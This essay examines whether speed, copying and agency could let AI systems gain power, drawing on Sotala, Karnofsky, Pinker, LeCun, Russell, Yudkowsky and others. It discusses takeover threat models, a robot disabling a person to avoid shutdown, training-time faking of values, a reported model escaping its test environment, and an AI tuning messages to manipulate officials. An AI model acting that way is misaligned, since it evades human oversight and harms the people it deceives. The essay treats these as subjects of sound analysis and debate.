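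Better memory could improve planning and judgement. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, draws on the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps. One of Klein's experts, a professor, used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. Unemployment rose more slowly than the professor expected, probably because the government was less ruthless about closing unproductive factories. A person can add that factor to the next forecast, but soon has too many to keep in mind. An AI might track thousands of factors and correct them when a prediction fails.

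However, adding memory chips would not be enough. Sotala notes that people with better working memory may simply be better at telling what is relevant. An AI that remembers everything still has to work out which facts are relevant.

Copying makes it easier to produce experts. Training a surgeon or a diplomat takes decades, and most of what they know is lost when they die. Once developers have trained an AI system, they need only computing power to run more copies of it. They would have to produce a rare combination of talents, such as a scientist's knowledge and a politician's feel for people, only once.

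Copies could also pool their experience. If 100,000 copies of an AI salesperson each had ten conversations a day, together they would have a million. A human salesperson who has ten every working day for 40 years has about 100,000, so the copies would gain ten careers' worth of experience every day. To benefit from it, the system has to keep learning while it works, and developers need a way to combine what different copies learn without degrading each copy's earlier learning.

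Finally, an AI could rehearse its actions before taking them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) compares human thought with evolution. In natural selection, a change is tested by whether animals live or die, whereas people can imagine the outcome and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expects machines that run such "what ifs" much faster still to bring a change as large as the one from animals to people. Before a difficult meeting, a person might imagine two or three ways it could go, while an AI might work through ten thousand.

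### Building persuasion from these parts

Persuasion is a good test of the argument because it seems so unlike mathematics. Suppose an AI is trying to persuade an official to approve a request. It could start with a general model of how people respond to one another. As Sotala points out, forums, email lists and videos contain vast records of social interaction, which an AI could download, along with psychology papers and guides to social skills, without meeting anyone.

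The AI then fits the model to this official. By 2015, fairly crude statistical methods based on Facebook "likes" could already assess people's personalities slightly more accurately than their friends could. The AI also remembers every earlier exchange, including the arguments that the official dismissed. It drafts many messages, predicts the response to each and sends the most promising one. When the official replies, it compares the reply with its prediction and corrects the model. Other copies do the same with other officials and share the corrections.

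If charm is mostly seeing what someone wants and responding well, prediction, memory and practice might be enough to produce it.

The rehearsals are the weak point of the argument, because an AI that misunderstands people will rehearse with imaginary people who behave as it wrongly expects. It could succeed in every rehearsal and still fail in the real conversation. The Go program AlphaGo could learn by playing against itself because the rules of Go specify exactly what each move does. Nobody has such rules for conversation, so Sotala concludes that an AI needs outside data to check its predictions about people. Recorded conversations can provide some, but they don't show how people would have responded if somebody had said something else.

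An AI could also know someone's personality and still fail to change their mind. People who suspect manipulation can consult a colleague, demand evidence or stop replying. The more often an AI uses a successful trick, the more likely its targets are to hear about it.

### How many expert-years a month?

How much work the copies could do depends mainly on computing power. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* made a rough estimate for autumn 2025, when OpenAI's main model was GPT-5:

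1. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, for running its models. These could perform about 10^25 operations a day.
2. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations for each token, which is a word or part of one. This and data on how much people used ChatGPT suggested about 19 trillion tokens a day.
3. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By this comparison, GPT-5 could do the thinking of about 80 million people.
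4. But GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on programming tasks that take a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full day's work. By this comparison, it could do the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people.

Epoch AI combined the two comparisons to estimate about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 400,000 and 300 million. It counted only tasks that AI could already do.

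To turn this into expert-years, suppose that the AI does the work as well as an expert, that it works every day of a 30-day month and that a human expert works 250 days a year. Then:

7 million × 30 ÷ 250 = 840,000 expert-years a month

Using Epoch AI's range, the result is between 48,000 and 36 million expert-years of work a month. Even 1% of the central figure of 840,000 would be 8,400. The leading AI companies had about 10,000 employees in total, who would do roughly 830 years of work in a month.

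The estimated number of AI workers depends heavily on how one converts computing power into work. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's gives only about 100,000 workers. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, estimates 6.8 million for the whole world in early 2026. It assumes that a digital employee produces 57.6 million tokens a month, about 12 times as many as a person would at Epoch AI's figure for human thinking speed, and that cloud services are idle half the time.

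The supply of chips has also grown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the world's AI computing power is equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and that OpenAI had 10% or somewhat more of the total at the end of 2025. That suggests OpenAI had the equivalent of around 2 million H100s, compared with the 1.1 million that Epoch AI assumed in the earlier estimate. The number of digital workers would roughly double if nothing else changed, but newer models may use more or less computing for the same work.

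A company that devotes all this computing power to one project has to take it from other uses. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* guesses that AI companies use about 60% of their computing power to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. Each copy of an AI that does research leaves less computing power for the experiments that would test its ideas. If the AI's ideas were no better than those of the best human researchers, the article argues, the company should run no copies. This tradeoff affects AI research more than persuasion or hacking, which need far fewer experiments on expensive chips.

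The same amount of computing can run many slow copies of an AI or fewer fast ones. Seven million copies at human speed do as much thinking as 140,000 copies at 50 times human speed, but each fast copy gets through about four years of thought in a month. Fast copies are far more useful for a long chain of reasoning that can't be divided among several minds. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its computing power. The forecast relies on large gains in software efficiency, so it partly assumes the self-improvement that the rest of the argument is meant to establish.

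### Danger without superintelligence

Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that enough AI systems could defeat humanity even if none was more capable than a skilled person. He imagines the first AI that can do whatever a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Suppose it takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The computing power used for training could then run the system for:

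10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The company that trained the AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so there might soon be billions. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks this should worry people however ordinary each member is.

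Karnofsky assumes much more computing power than any company had in 2025. The chips that ran OpenAI's models that autumn would have needed more than 270 years to perform 10^30 operations. If each copy needed as much computing power as Karnofsky assumes, those chips could have supported about 1.2 million copies at once. But he was imagining an AI that arrives around 2036, and Amodei expects clusters large enough for millions of copies by about 2027. *Counting AGIs* (2024) notes that 100 million AI workers, each as productive as a typical American, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce.

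Karnofsky's argument shows that enough AIs might be dangerous without being superintelligent, but it doesn't show that charm or cunning follows from general intelligence. He starts by assuming a system that can do everything a remote worker can do, which includes ordinary human social skills. He also assumes that the copies coordinate against people, to explore what would happen if they did. The copies would run on machines that people own, and Karnofsky expects them to get round this by recruiting human allies or hiding their activity on company servers. That would take some of the cunning that, according to the objection, an AI might lack.

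### What the argument takes for granted

The claim that speed, memory and copying can supply the missing qualities depends on four premises:

- The system's way of learning works for social and practical skills as well as for mathematics and programming.
- The system is already good enough at a skill for more thinking to help.
- The work doesn't have to wait for events, and copies can divide it or one fast copy can think it through.
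- Past records or new attempts provide enough feedback to correct the system's mistakes.

Vinge himself gives the best-known reason to doubt that more thinking always helps. He asks the reader to imagine speeding up a dog's mind enormously: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" A million fast dogs presumably wouldn't do much better. Speed and copying multiply what a system can already do, but they don't help with a problem it can't begin to understand. An AI may understand mathematics well enough for extra speed to help, yet have such poor political judgement, say, that running it faster wouldn't improve its advice.

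Vinge allows that a dog might do better if somebody cleverly rewired its mind before speeding it up. Bostrom's idea of indirect reach amounts to a machine that does its own rewiring, so the argument here depends on self-improvement. Vinge's objection is much weaker if AI systems can improve the quality of their own thinking, but it stands if they can only make themselves cheaper and faster to run.

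Differences in quality matter a great deal among people, who all have the same number of hours in a day. Sotala cites a long-running study of exceptionally able young people in the United States. About 1% of the general population hold a patent. Among the top 1% in ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter and 7.5% of the highest quarter held one, as did 19% of people at the one-in-10,000 level. So extra ability seems to keep helping even at the top of the human range. But patents measure technical success, so these figures are little evidence about charisma or cunning.

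Adding copies can help less than adding speed. Grace gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who ran ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Human groups partly make up for this because their members know different things and try different approaches. Identical copies begin with the same knowledge and blind spots, so a thousand of them may all make the same mistake. Developers could give them different training or instructions, but the copies would then lose some of the ease of sharing that makes them attractive.

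In the discussion below Grace's guide, one commenter doubts that adding researchers, even varied ones, increases total output. By the commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. Total output would then have stayed flat, perhaps because scientists can read and use only a small part of what others publish. Others think the easy discoveries ran out. One physicist says experiments on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, went from fairly simple to extraordinarily difficult within a few years. If output stayed flat because scientists can't keep up with one another's work, AI systems that read everything could largely fix that, but if the remaining problems are harder, they will be harder for AI too.

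### Skills that the world teaches slowly

People become experts by acting, finding out what happened and adjusting. Sotala cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who lists weather forecasters, chess masters, test pilots and accountants among the experts who perform well, and clinical psychologists, judges, parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those who don't. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns whether it rained, while an intelligence analyst faces a new situation each time and may never find out who was right.

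Many of the jobs on the second list involve judging people or foreseeing what they will do, which is close to the judgement that AI lacks, according to the original objection. More copies would not create the missing feedback. A company's AI systems might do 840,000 years of thinking in a month, but the outside world would have moved on by only a month. If a strategy takes five years to succeed or fail, even a million copies have to wait five years for the result. They can try different strategies at the same time only when there are many separate targets, such as consumers, and not when there is just one, such as the Chinese government.

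Some things may be impossible for any mind to predict. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than ordinary newspaper readers. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who held opposing views of expert intuition, agreed that the task was to blame. They argue that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody could have predicted how.

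Sotala thinks people are still well short of these limits. In a later forecasting tournament, the best volunteers, known as superforecasters, had an average error score of 0.25 after a year, compared with 0.37 for the other participants. A perfect score is 0, and guessing would score 0.5. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away, mostly without special knowledge of the subjects. Weather forecasting was largely guesswork until meteorologists had better theories, so a better forecaster might find some fields more predictable than people do now.

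This is good evidence that an AI could out-predict most people over months. Sotala concludes that an AI could plausibly take over within days or weeks, because no known limit rules it out. But the lack of a proven limit doesn't make such a rapid takeover likely. Most of the superforecasters' questions had clear answers within a year, and a forecaster learns far more from such questions than from a first attempt at seizing power.

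The lack of feedback affects people as well. If nobody can foresee how a war or a revolution will turn out, the AI doesn't need to be a great strategist to match its human opponents. To beat them, it would have to use skills it can practise, such as hacking, making money or persuading one person at a time.

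## The view that AI systems are tools without aims

An AI that can hack, make money and persuade people does harm only if something directs those skills towards a harmful end. On the tool view, that something will be a person. Some who hold this view argue that a machine has no reason to want power. Others accept that it might come to want power, and propose designs to prevent this.

### The wish to dominate comes from evolution

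The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the best-known version of this view. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and argues that the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he explains that people confuse the two because natural selection is competitive, so human reasoning comes with a desire to beat rivals and gather resources.

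The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun use evidence from animals to make the same case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. AI systems never had to survive and reproduce, so they did not need to evolve a survival instinct.

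Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, thinks that no programmer would bother to give a machine greed or vengefulness. He also cites the science writer Michael Chorost's claim that an AI without feelings could not want anything. Torres (2017) replies in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* that a heat-seeking missile has no feelings but still strikes its target.

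Pinker, Zador and LeCun make a good case that intelligence by itself does not produce a wish to rule. But evolution is only one possible source of such a wish. Another is the text that language models learn from, since evolved creatures wrote it. In a February 2026 post, reproduced in the blog article *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun himself calls language models unsafe because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. A model could therefore imitate an ambitious person, or one afraid of dying, without having evolved. However, imitating ambition in one conversation is very different from pursuing power consistently.

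Selection could also act on AI systems directly, because developers keep and copy the versions that do well and discard the rest. *The Selfish Machine* compares this to domestication. AI companies can choose obedient systems, as dog breeders chose tame animals. The comparison is reassuring only while people do the choosing, because systems that copied themselves without supervision would compete much as wild animals do.

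### Systems that answer but do not act

Ten years before arguing that AIs could defeat humanity by sheer numbers, Holden Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints, is Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. It scores possible routes and displays the best ones, and the driver can ask for another or ignore them all.

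In Karnofsky's scheme, an agent works out which action would most increase some quantity and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but shows the result to a person, along with the likely effects and some alternatives. He thought even a very general AI could work as a tool, and that it would be much safer than an agent.

Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, where he called the proposal a "planning Oracle". A driver can judge a route because only time, distance and perhaps tolls matter. A plan to cure a disease might have thousands of steps and far more consequences than anyone could read through. The system has to decide which consequences to mention, and to do that well it needs a good idea of what people care about. Someone who approves a plan without understanding it provides little protection.

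A defender of tools can reply that other tools could search the plan for flaws, and that people can refuse any plan they don't understand. That seems right, but the plans they refuse may be the ones for which they most wanted a superhuman planner.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, has revived the idea. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, and that could also monitor AI agents. Unlike Pinker, Bengio takes the danger from agents seriously and mentions deception and self-preservation among the risks. In his view, AI will not lack aims by default, so people must deliberately build it that way.

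### Many services and no single agent

The engineer Eric Drexler offered another design in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, based on how AI development already works. Developers build systems for bounded tasks, such as translating a document or testing a program. Each system gets a limited amount of time and computing power for its task, and stops when it has finished. As these systems improve and spread, they could together do everything people expect of a superintelligent agent, though no part of the collection would have plans for the world at large.

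Suppose a city wants a new transport system. One service could propose designs, others could estimate costs and look for dangers, and the council could choose among the results. Drexler extends this to AI research. Services could automate one research task after another, so progress might become very fast without any system rewriting itself. He can therefore accept something close to an intelligence explosion and still deny that it must produce a superintelligent agent.

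Coordinating the services is difficult. People slow everything down if they pass the work from each service to the next, but an AI system that does this begins to look like an agent. Drexler answers that coordination can also be a bounded task, with a fixed budget and a plan that people approve. This could work for a transport system. It is harder for ongoing jobs, such as running a company or defending a network, where people can't list all the decisions in advance. Drexler also doesn't claim that agents are impossible, and if cheap, excellent services were widespread, anyone who wanted an agent would have most of the parts.

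### Aims that people build in

Unlike Bengio, LeCun rejects the idea of AI without goals in the February 2026 post, because he thinks no system can do anything useful without an objective. He wants AI that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give it, within guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives some of his examples of guardrails, which range from subservience to humans to not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

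LeCun (2024) told a Harvard audience that such systems should be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is extra training that makes bad behaviour less likely. In LeCun's design, the system would predict the results of each possible action and choose only among those that satisfy the guardrails.

LeCun's systems would be tools in a weaker sense, because they could plan and act for themselves while people chose their goals. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun expects the relationship between scientists and AI to resemble the one between a PhD adviser and a student for a long time, with people remaining the boss even of systems that are better at research. He has also pointed out, in a post that Futurism quotes, that political and business leaders routinely direct advisers who are smarter than they are.

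Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has a similar view. In a November 2025 essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he called for very capable systems that serve people and stay within set limits, and he rejected unbounded systems with a high degree of autonomy.

Hinton thinks trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work. He wants developers to give them something like a mother's instinct to care for a less capable child. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own proposal, and both face the problem of how to build the instinct or guardrail into the machine. Even a system that can't break its rules applies them to its own picture of the world, so it will avoid running people over only if it recognises them as people. "Subservience" is harder still, because the system would need to distinguish between advising the person who gives the orders honestly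 and manipulating them.

### Independence cuts both ways

Pinker's claim that goals are separate from intelligence is close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as part of the case that superintelligent AI could be dangerous. If goals and intelligence are independent, a machine could be superintelligent without seeking power, but also without having goals that are good for people. Torres compares people to ants in the way of builders, who bulldoze the colony to put up houses even though they have nothing against ants.

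Pinker also rejects the worry that machines will take their instructions too literally. In one example, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they involve a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains yet too stupid to see what its makers meant. He argues that interpreting what a speaker intends is part of intelligence.

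But an agent can understand what someone wants without trying to provide it, as successful fraudsters do. If goals are separate from intelligence, as Pinker says, then more intelligence helps a machine understand what people mean without giving it any reason to comply. Pinker could reply that developers will make "do what the user means" the goal, so that greater intelligence helps. That plan is sensible, but safety would then depend on developers succeeding in giving the machine that goal.

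AI Impacts points out that image generators almost never draw a face without a nose, although nobody wrote them a rule about noses. A system that learned human values from examples might match them equally closely. But AI Impacts also says that a system might understand its situation and imitate the intended values during training so that it could follow its own later. Developers could not tell the difference from good results in training.

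### Why a harmless goal might be enough

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, unless its designers took precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off and try to acquire more resources, because both would help it win. Bostrom later generalised this into a list of instrumental goals, which also includes keeping one's present aims and getting better technology. On this argument, a machine doesn't need a wish to dominate in order to pursue such goals, so facts about testosterone and orangutans do not count against the argument.

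The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the argument to LeCun and Zador in a 2019 Facebook exchange, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Pressing the button is the best policy, however small the risk of being switched off. Russell considers this a simple mathematical observation.

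Invented numbers help show what the two sides disagreed about. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 5% chance that someone switches the robot off first. The robot could lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch.

| What matters besides the coffee | Leave people alone | Disable the person | Lock the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| A 10% chance that others stop the robot if it disables someone | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 |
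| A penalty of 0.5 for harming someone | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1 |

Russell's case is in the top row. The middle row is Zador's objection that attacking people is risky for a robot that isn't all-powerful, because they retaliate. The bottom row is LeCun's main objection. He wrote that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out a safeguard, just as a carmaker would have to be to leave out the brakes.

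Both objections work against the button, but neither rules out the robot locking the door. Zador had suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field round its switch without harming anyone. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. Richard Mallah, who also took part, argued more generally that there are too many such exceptions for designers to write each one into the objective.

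LeCun had other answers:

- **The goal ends.** Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself. This is a good reply for errands. It is a poor one for open-ended jobs, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market.
- **People can correct the objective.** Facebook stopped maximising clicks when it saw the effects. Russell took the same example as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. Correction also depends on the system still allowing it, and a machine might resist because a new objective would interfere with its present one.
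- **Another machine could stop it.** LeCun thinks that an AI built only to neutralise a rogue AI would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. People would then have to trust the guardian.

Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept even a 0.1% risk of extinction. TurnTrout, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, thinks all of them missed the main question of how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a system learns to seek it, given the real world and the goals a system is likely to have. Russell's example establishes that a harmless goal can be enough to make a system seek power, but it can't establish how often that will happen.

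The argument is also compatible with much of what its critics say about machines following instructions. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that computers have no goals beyond their instructions, and that anything else they do is a bug. He wrote this just after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Kaplan stresses that the model then finished its assigned task and reported back. According to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun told Fortune that agents in such incidents were doing what people had asked, and he blamed badly designed containment. If Kaplan and LeCun are right, such incidents are evidence against the idea that machines invent their own goals. But Russell's robot doesn't invent a goal either,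 since it disables a person in order to get the coffee somebody asked for.

### Why people may not settle for tools

Karnofsky, Drexler and Bengio describe AI that people could build. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will build agents anyway.

One reason developers may build agents instead of tools is that agents are more useful. A map shows a traveller how to get to the airport, but a taxi takes them there. When a person has to approve every step, the system can work only as fast as that person, which is too slow for high-speed trading and a handicap in most other work. A company that keeps its AI as an adviser may lose to one that lets it act.

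Branwen's other reason is that agents should also be better at thinking. An agent can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and how long to spend on a problem, and can learn from the results, while a pure tool can use only what its user supplies. If Branwen is right, forbidding AI to act would make its answers worse, and Bengio's Scientist AI would start with a disadvantage even in science.

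The economic part of this prediction has held up well. AI companies now sell agents, and making one from a language model can take little more than a program that carries out the step the model suggests, returns the result to the model and requests the next step. Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents still holds, but it is an unreliable basis for safety because a user can turn a tool into an agent in an afternoon.

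However, buyers who want a system that acts may not want one that pursues its goal relentlessly. AI Impacts notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If a system's relentless pursuit of a goal has bad side effects, its owner will suffer some of them and may choose a less relentless system. But the owner doesn't suffer all of them, so AI Impacts expects the market to favour more agency than is good for society. Laws could reduce that excess, and Bengio wants regulation as well as a safer design.

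### Whether training produces wanting

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that developers will produce systems with aims whether or not they intend to. Training strengthens whatever inside a system led to success. A memorised response may be enough for a short task, but something usually goes wrong during a long one, and the system then succeeds only if it notices the obstacle, finds a way round it and keeps going. Training on many long tasks should therefore strengthen a general habit of steering towards a result.

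Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" to describe behavior and make no claim about feelings. A chess program "wants" to protect its queen in the sense that it reliably finds moves that do so, whatever its opponent tries.

They also expect the system to have the wrong aims. Humans evolved a taste for sweetness because it led their ancestors to nourishing food. People now make drinks with artificial sweeteners, which satisfy that taste without providing nourishment. A system trained to be helpful might likewise end up pursuing something that merely coincided with helpfulness during training.

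The argument depends on the habit carrying over from training to new situations and serving aims that last beyond a single task. AI Impacts gives reasons to doubt both. It imagines a housework robot made of a huge number of simple reflexes, each a movement for a particular situation. Such a robot could keep a house tidy without ever looking for new ways to make it tidier. A system might also plan and forecast like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, yet never consider taking over the world for Walmart's sake.

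Yudkowsky and Soares make the fair reply that reflexes fail in situations nobody prepared for. Reflexes become less useful as tasks get longer and more varied, and customers want long, varied tasks done. Yudkowsky and Soares find it harder to show that AI systems will have lasting aims. AI Impacts observes that someone who cares only about winning a timed game of chess shouldn't spend the time gathering resources. Similarly, training that scores each task separately gives a system no obvious reason to care what happens after the task. Such training may make a system very persistent within a task, which is enough for Russell's problem to arise, without making it plan for years.

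### A tool in the wrong hands

None of these arguments matters if the danger comes from the people who use AI. Zador and LeCun accept that people will almost certainly turn AI into a weapon. They take comfort in the robots remaining under human command, "and we will have only ourselves to blame", but that offers little reassurance to the people those weapons are used against.

Pinker doubts that a malicious user could cause a catastrophe. He argues that such a person would have to be technically brilliant and want to commit mass murder, then recruit a team of perfectly loyal and competent accomplices and avoid detection, betrayal and bad luck.

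This argument was stronger in 2015 than it is now. Pinker assumed that AI was progressing very slowly, which would leave plenty of time for corrections, and that the plotter needs other people. If AI systems can supply the expertise and do the work, the plotter needs fewer accomplices, so there is less risk that one of them will go to the police. The plot could still be detected in other ways or fail through bad luck.

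Kaplan answers that defenders will have the same tools. He accepts that AI could help design a deadly virus, but says it could also develop vaccines quickly, perhaps even a universal one. This works only if the vaccine arrives in time, and it has to go through factories and clinics while the virus spreads by itself.

Bengio raised a different concern in the 2019 debate, that AI could concentrate power in a single person or organisation whose interests conflict with the common good, even without being superintelligent. The user might be a government or a company acting legally, and Pinker's obstacles would hardly apply, since an institution already has staff and doesn't need to hide.

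The obvious remedy is to build systems that refuse some requests. LeCun's guardrails would do this, and Kaplan wants regulation to limit what people may do with AI. But if developers build a system that refuses to help anyone commit a massacre, they have given it an aim that overrides its user's, and they have to get that aim right.

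## The view that power does not come from intelligence

An AI system with dangerous aims would still need the power to carry them out. According to one version of the objection, intelligence provides little of that power, because power depends mostly on what other people are willing to do.

### Authority and trust

Patel argues in a May 2026 essay that power does not come from intelligence. If intelligence means success in achieving goals, he notes, Donald Trump would rank near the top, but people who talk about superintelligence don't have a more extreme Trump in mind. If it means skill with abstract ideas, he argues, the people who have the most of it, such as physicists, are not the most powerful.

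Patel argues that power comes from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate. Trump can command an army because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, and that government gives him authority as president. A cleverer person without the office could give the same orders, but nobody would obey. Patel thinks people who imagine an AI winning power by brilliant scheming get their intuitions from games designed to reward strategic reasoning, such as Go and Diplomacy.

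Patel accepts that AI could be good at politics, since a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But companies are making AI more intelligent by training it on valuable tasks such as programming, and he sees only a weak connection between skill at those tasks and power.

That is a good reason to doubt that a superhuman programmer would automatically be a superhuman politician, but it is much weaker evidence that intelligence matters little for power. A commenter under Patel's essay asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, and points out that power can require intelligence as well as charisma, ambition and a taste for risk. Clever people also far outnumber positions of great power, so most of them would be powerless even if nobody could get to the top without being clever.

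An AI might also combine talents that rarely occur together in people. Another reader, replying to Patel, notes that a brilliant physicist may be hopeless with people, while Trump knows too little about physics and technology to see everything his authority makes possible. An AI trained on the right data could have a great physicist's understanding and a successful politician's feel for people, and thousands of copies could pursue the same goals. This answers Patel's point about skills better than his point about authority, because the AI would still start without an office, an army or a reputation. Human politicians usually spend decades getting these, and voters and officials may be less willing to give them to a machine.

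The *Superintelligence FAQ* uses the example of lions in zoos to connect intelligence with power. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* distinguishes what makes a species powerful from what makes an individual powerful in a world that already has markets and governments. People can put lions in zoos because they have guns, vehicles and steel cages, which many generations developed together. One unarmed person facing a lion has none of that advantage. The comparison therefore better supports the claim that a civilisation of AIs could overpower people than the claim that one clever program could.

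### Why thinking cannot replace experiments

An AI that nobody trusts might try to gain power by inventing new technology. In The Technium's *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticises one such story. In the story, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how to design artificial proteins a few hours later, and emails orders to laboratories. The proteins arrive by courier two days later and, when mixed, assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build more advanced ones.

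Kelly calls the mistake behind the story "thinkism", the idea that a sufficiently intelligent mind can solve problems by thought alone. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. Someone has to run experiments, and a cell's metabolism can't be hurried. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can help, but researchers have to check them against real systems, which run at their own speed. Kelly (2017) makes the point more generally, including among his "heresies" about superhuman AI the claim that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

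Kelly expects AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly. His argument counts against a takeover that relies on new inventions and happens within days, but it is much weaker against an AI that uses existing technology or has years to act. It also doesn't apply to mathematics, where proofs don't need a laboratory and AI has advanced especially far.

### Intelligence, knowledge and permission to act

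Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, builds a similar complaint into a model. Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, scores an agent from 0 to 1 on intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C). Control means the actions it can actually carry out, given its permissions, tools and physical access. The agent's impact on the world is then:

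impact = IKC + KC + C

The first term represents new discoveries, which need all three. The second represents known procedures, which an agent can follow without much intelligence. The last represents what authority can do without understanding, as when someone of ordinary ability inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm.

Every term in the formula contains C, for control, so an agent that can't act has no impact, however intelligent it is. A genius who scores 1 for intelligence and knowledge but only 0.1 for control has an impact of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.3. A ruler who scores 0.1 for intelligence, 0.3 for knowledge and 0.9 for control has an impact of about 1.2, four times as much. Luuk offers the formula as an accounting device, not a measured law, so the exact numbers shouldn't be taken seriously. The formula also takes control as given, while much of the dispute is about whether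 an intelligent agent could get more of it.

Luuk argues that intelligence needs knowledge, and gives the example of Archimedes. He may have been as gifted as Einstein, but he could not have discovered relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and the results of experiments that nobody had yet performed. A superintelligent AI would likewise start with the knowledge of its own time and would have to test new ideas to get further.

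Luuk's model of testing gives the agent a pool of hypotheses, of which a share r are productive. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the best hypothesis in the pool, and otherwise it picks one at random. Its chance of picking a productive one is therefore:

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

Every test takes equally long, whoever chose the hypothesis. The better chooser's advantage in speed is therefore the ratio of the two agents' chances:

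M = π(β_high) / π(β_low)

A perfect chooser has a β of 1.0 and a chance of success of 1. Its advantage over a poor chooser with a β of 0.1 is M = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9r).

| Share of hypotheses that are productive | Poor chooser's chance per test | Perfect chooser's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 1.8 times |
| 10% | 19% | 5.3 times |
| 1% | 10.9% | 9.2 times |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 9.9 times |

As productive hypotheses become rarer, the advantage approaches a factor of 10 but never exceeds it. Luuk concludes that intelligence can speed up discovery only up to a limit, however difficult the task.

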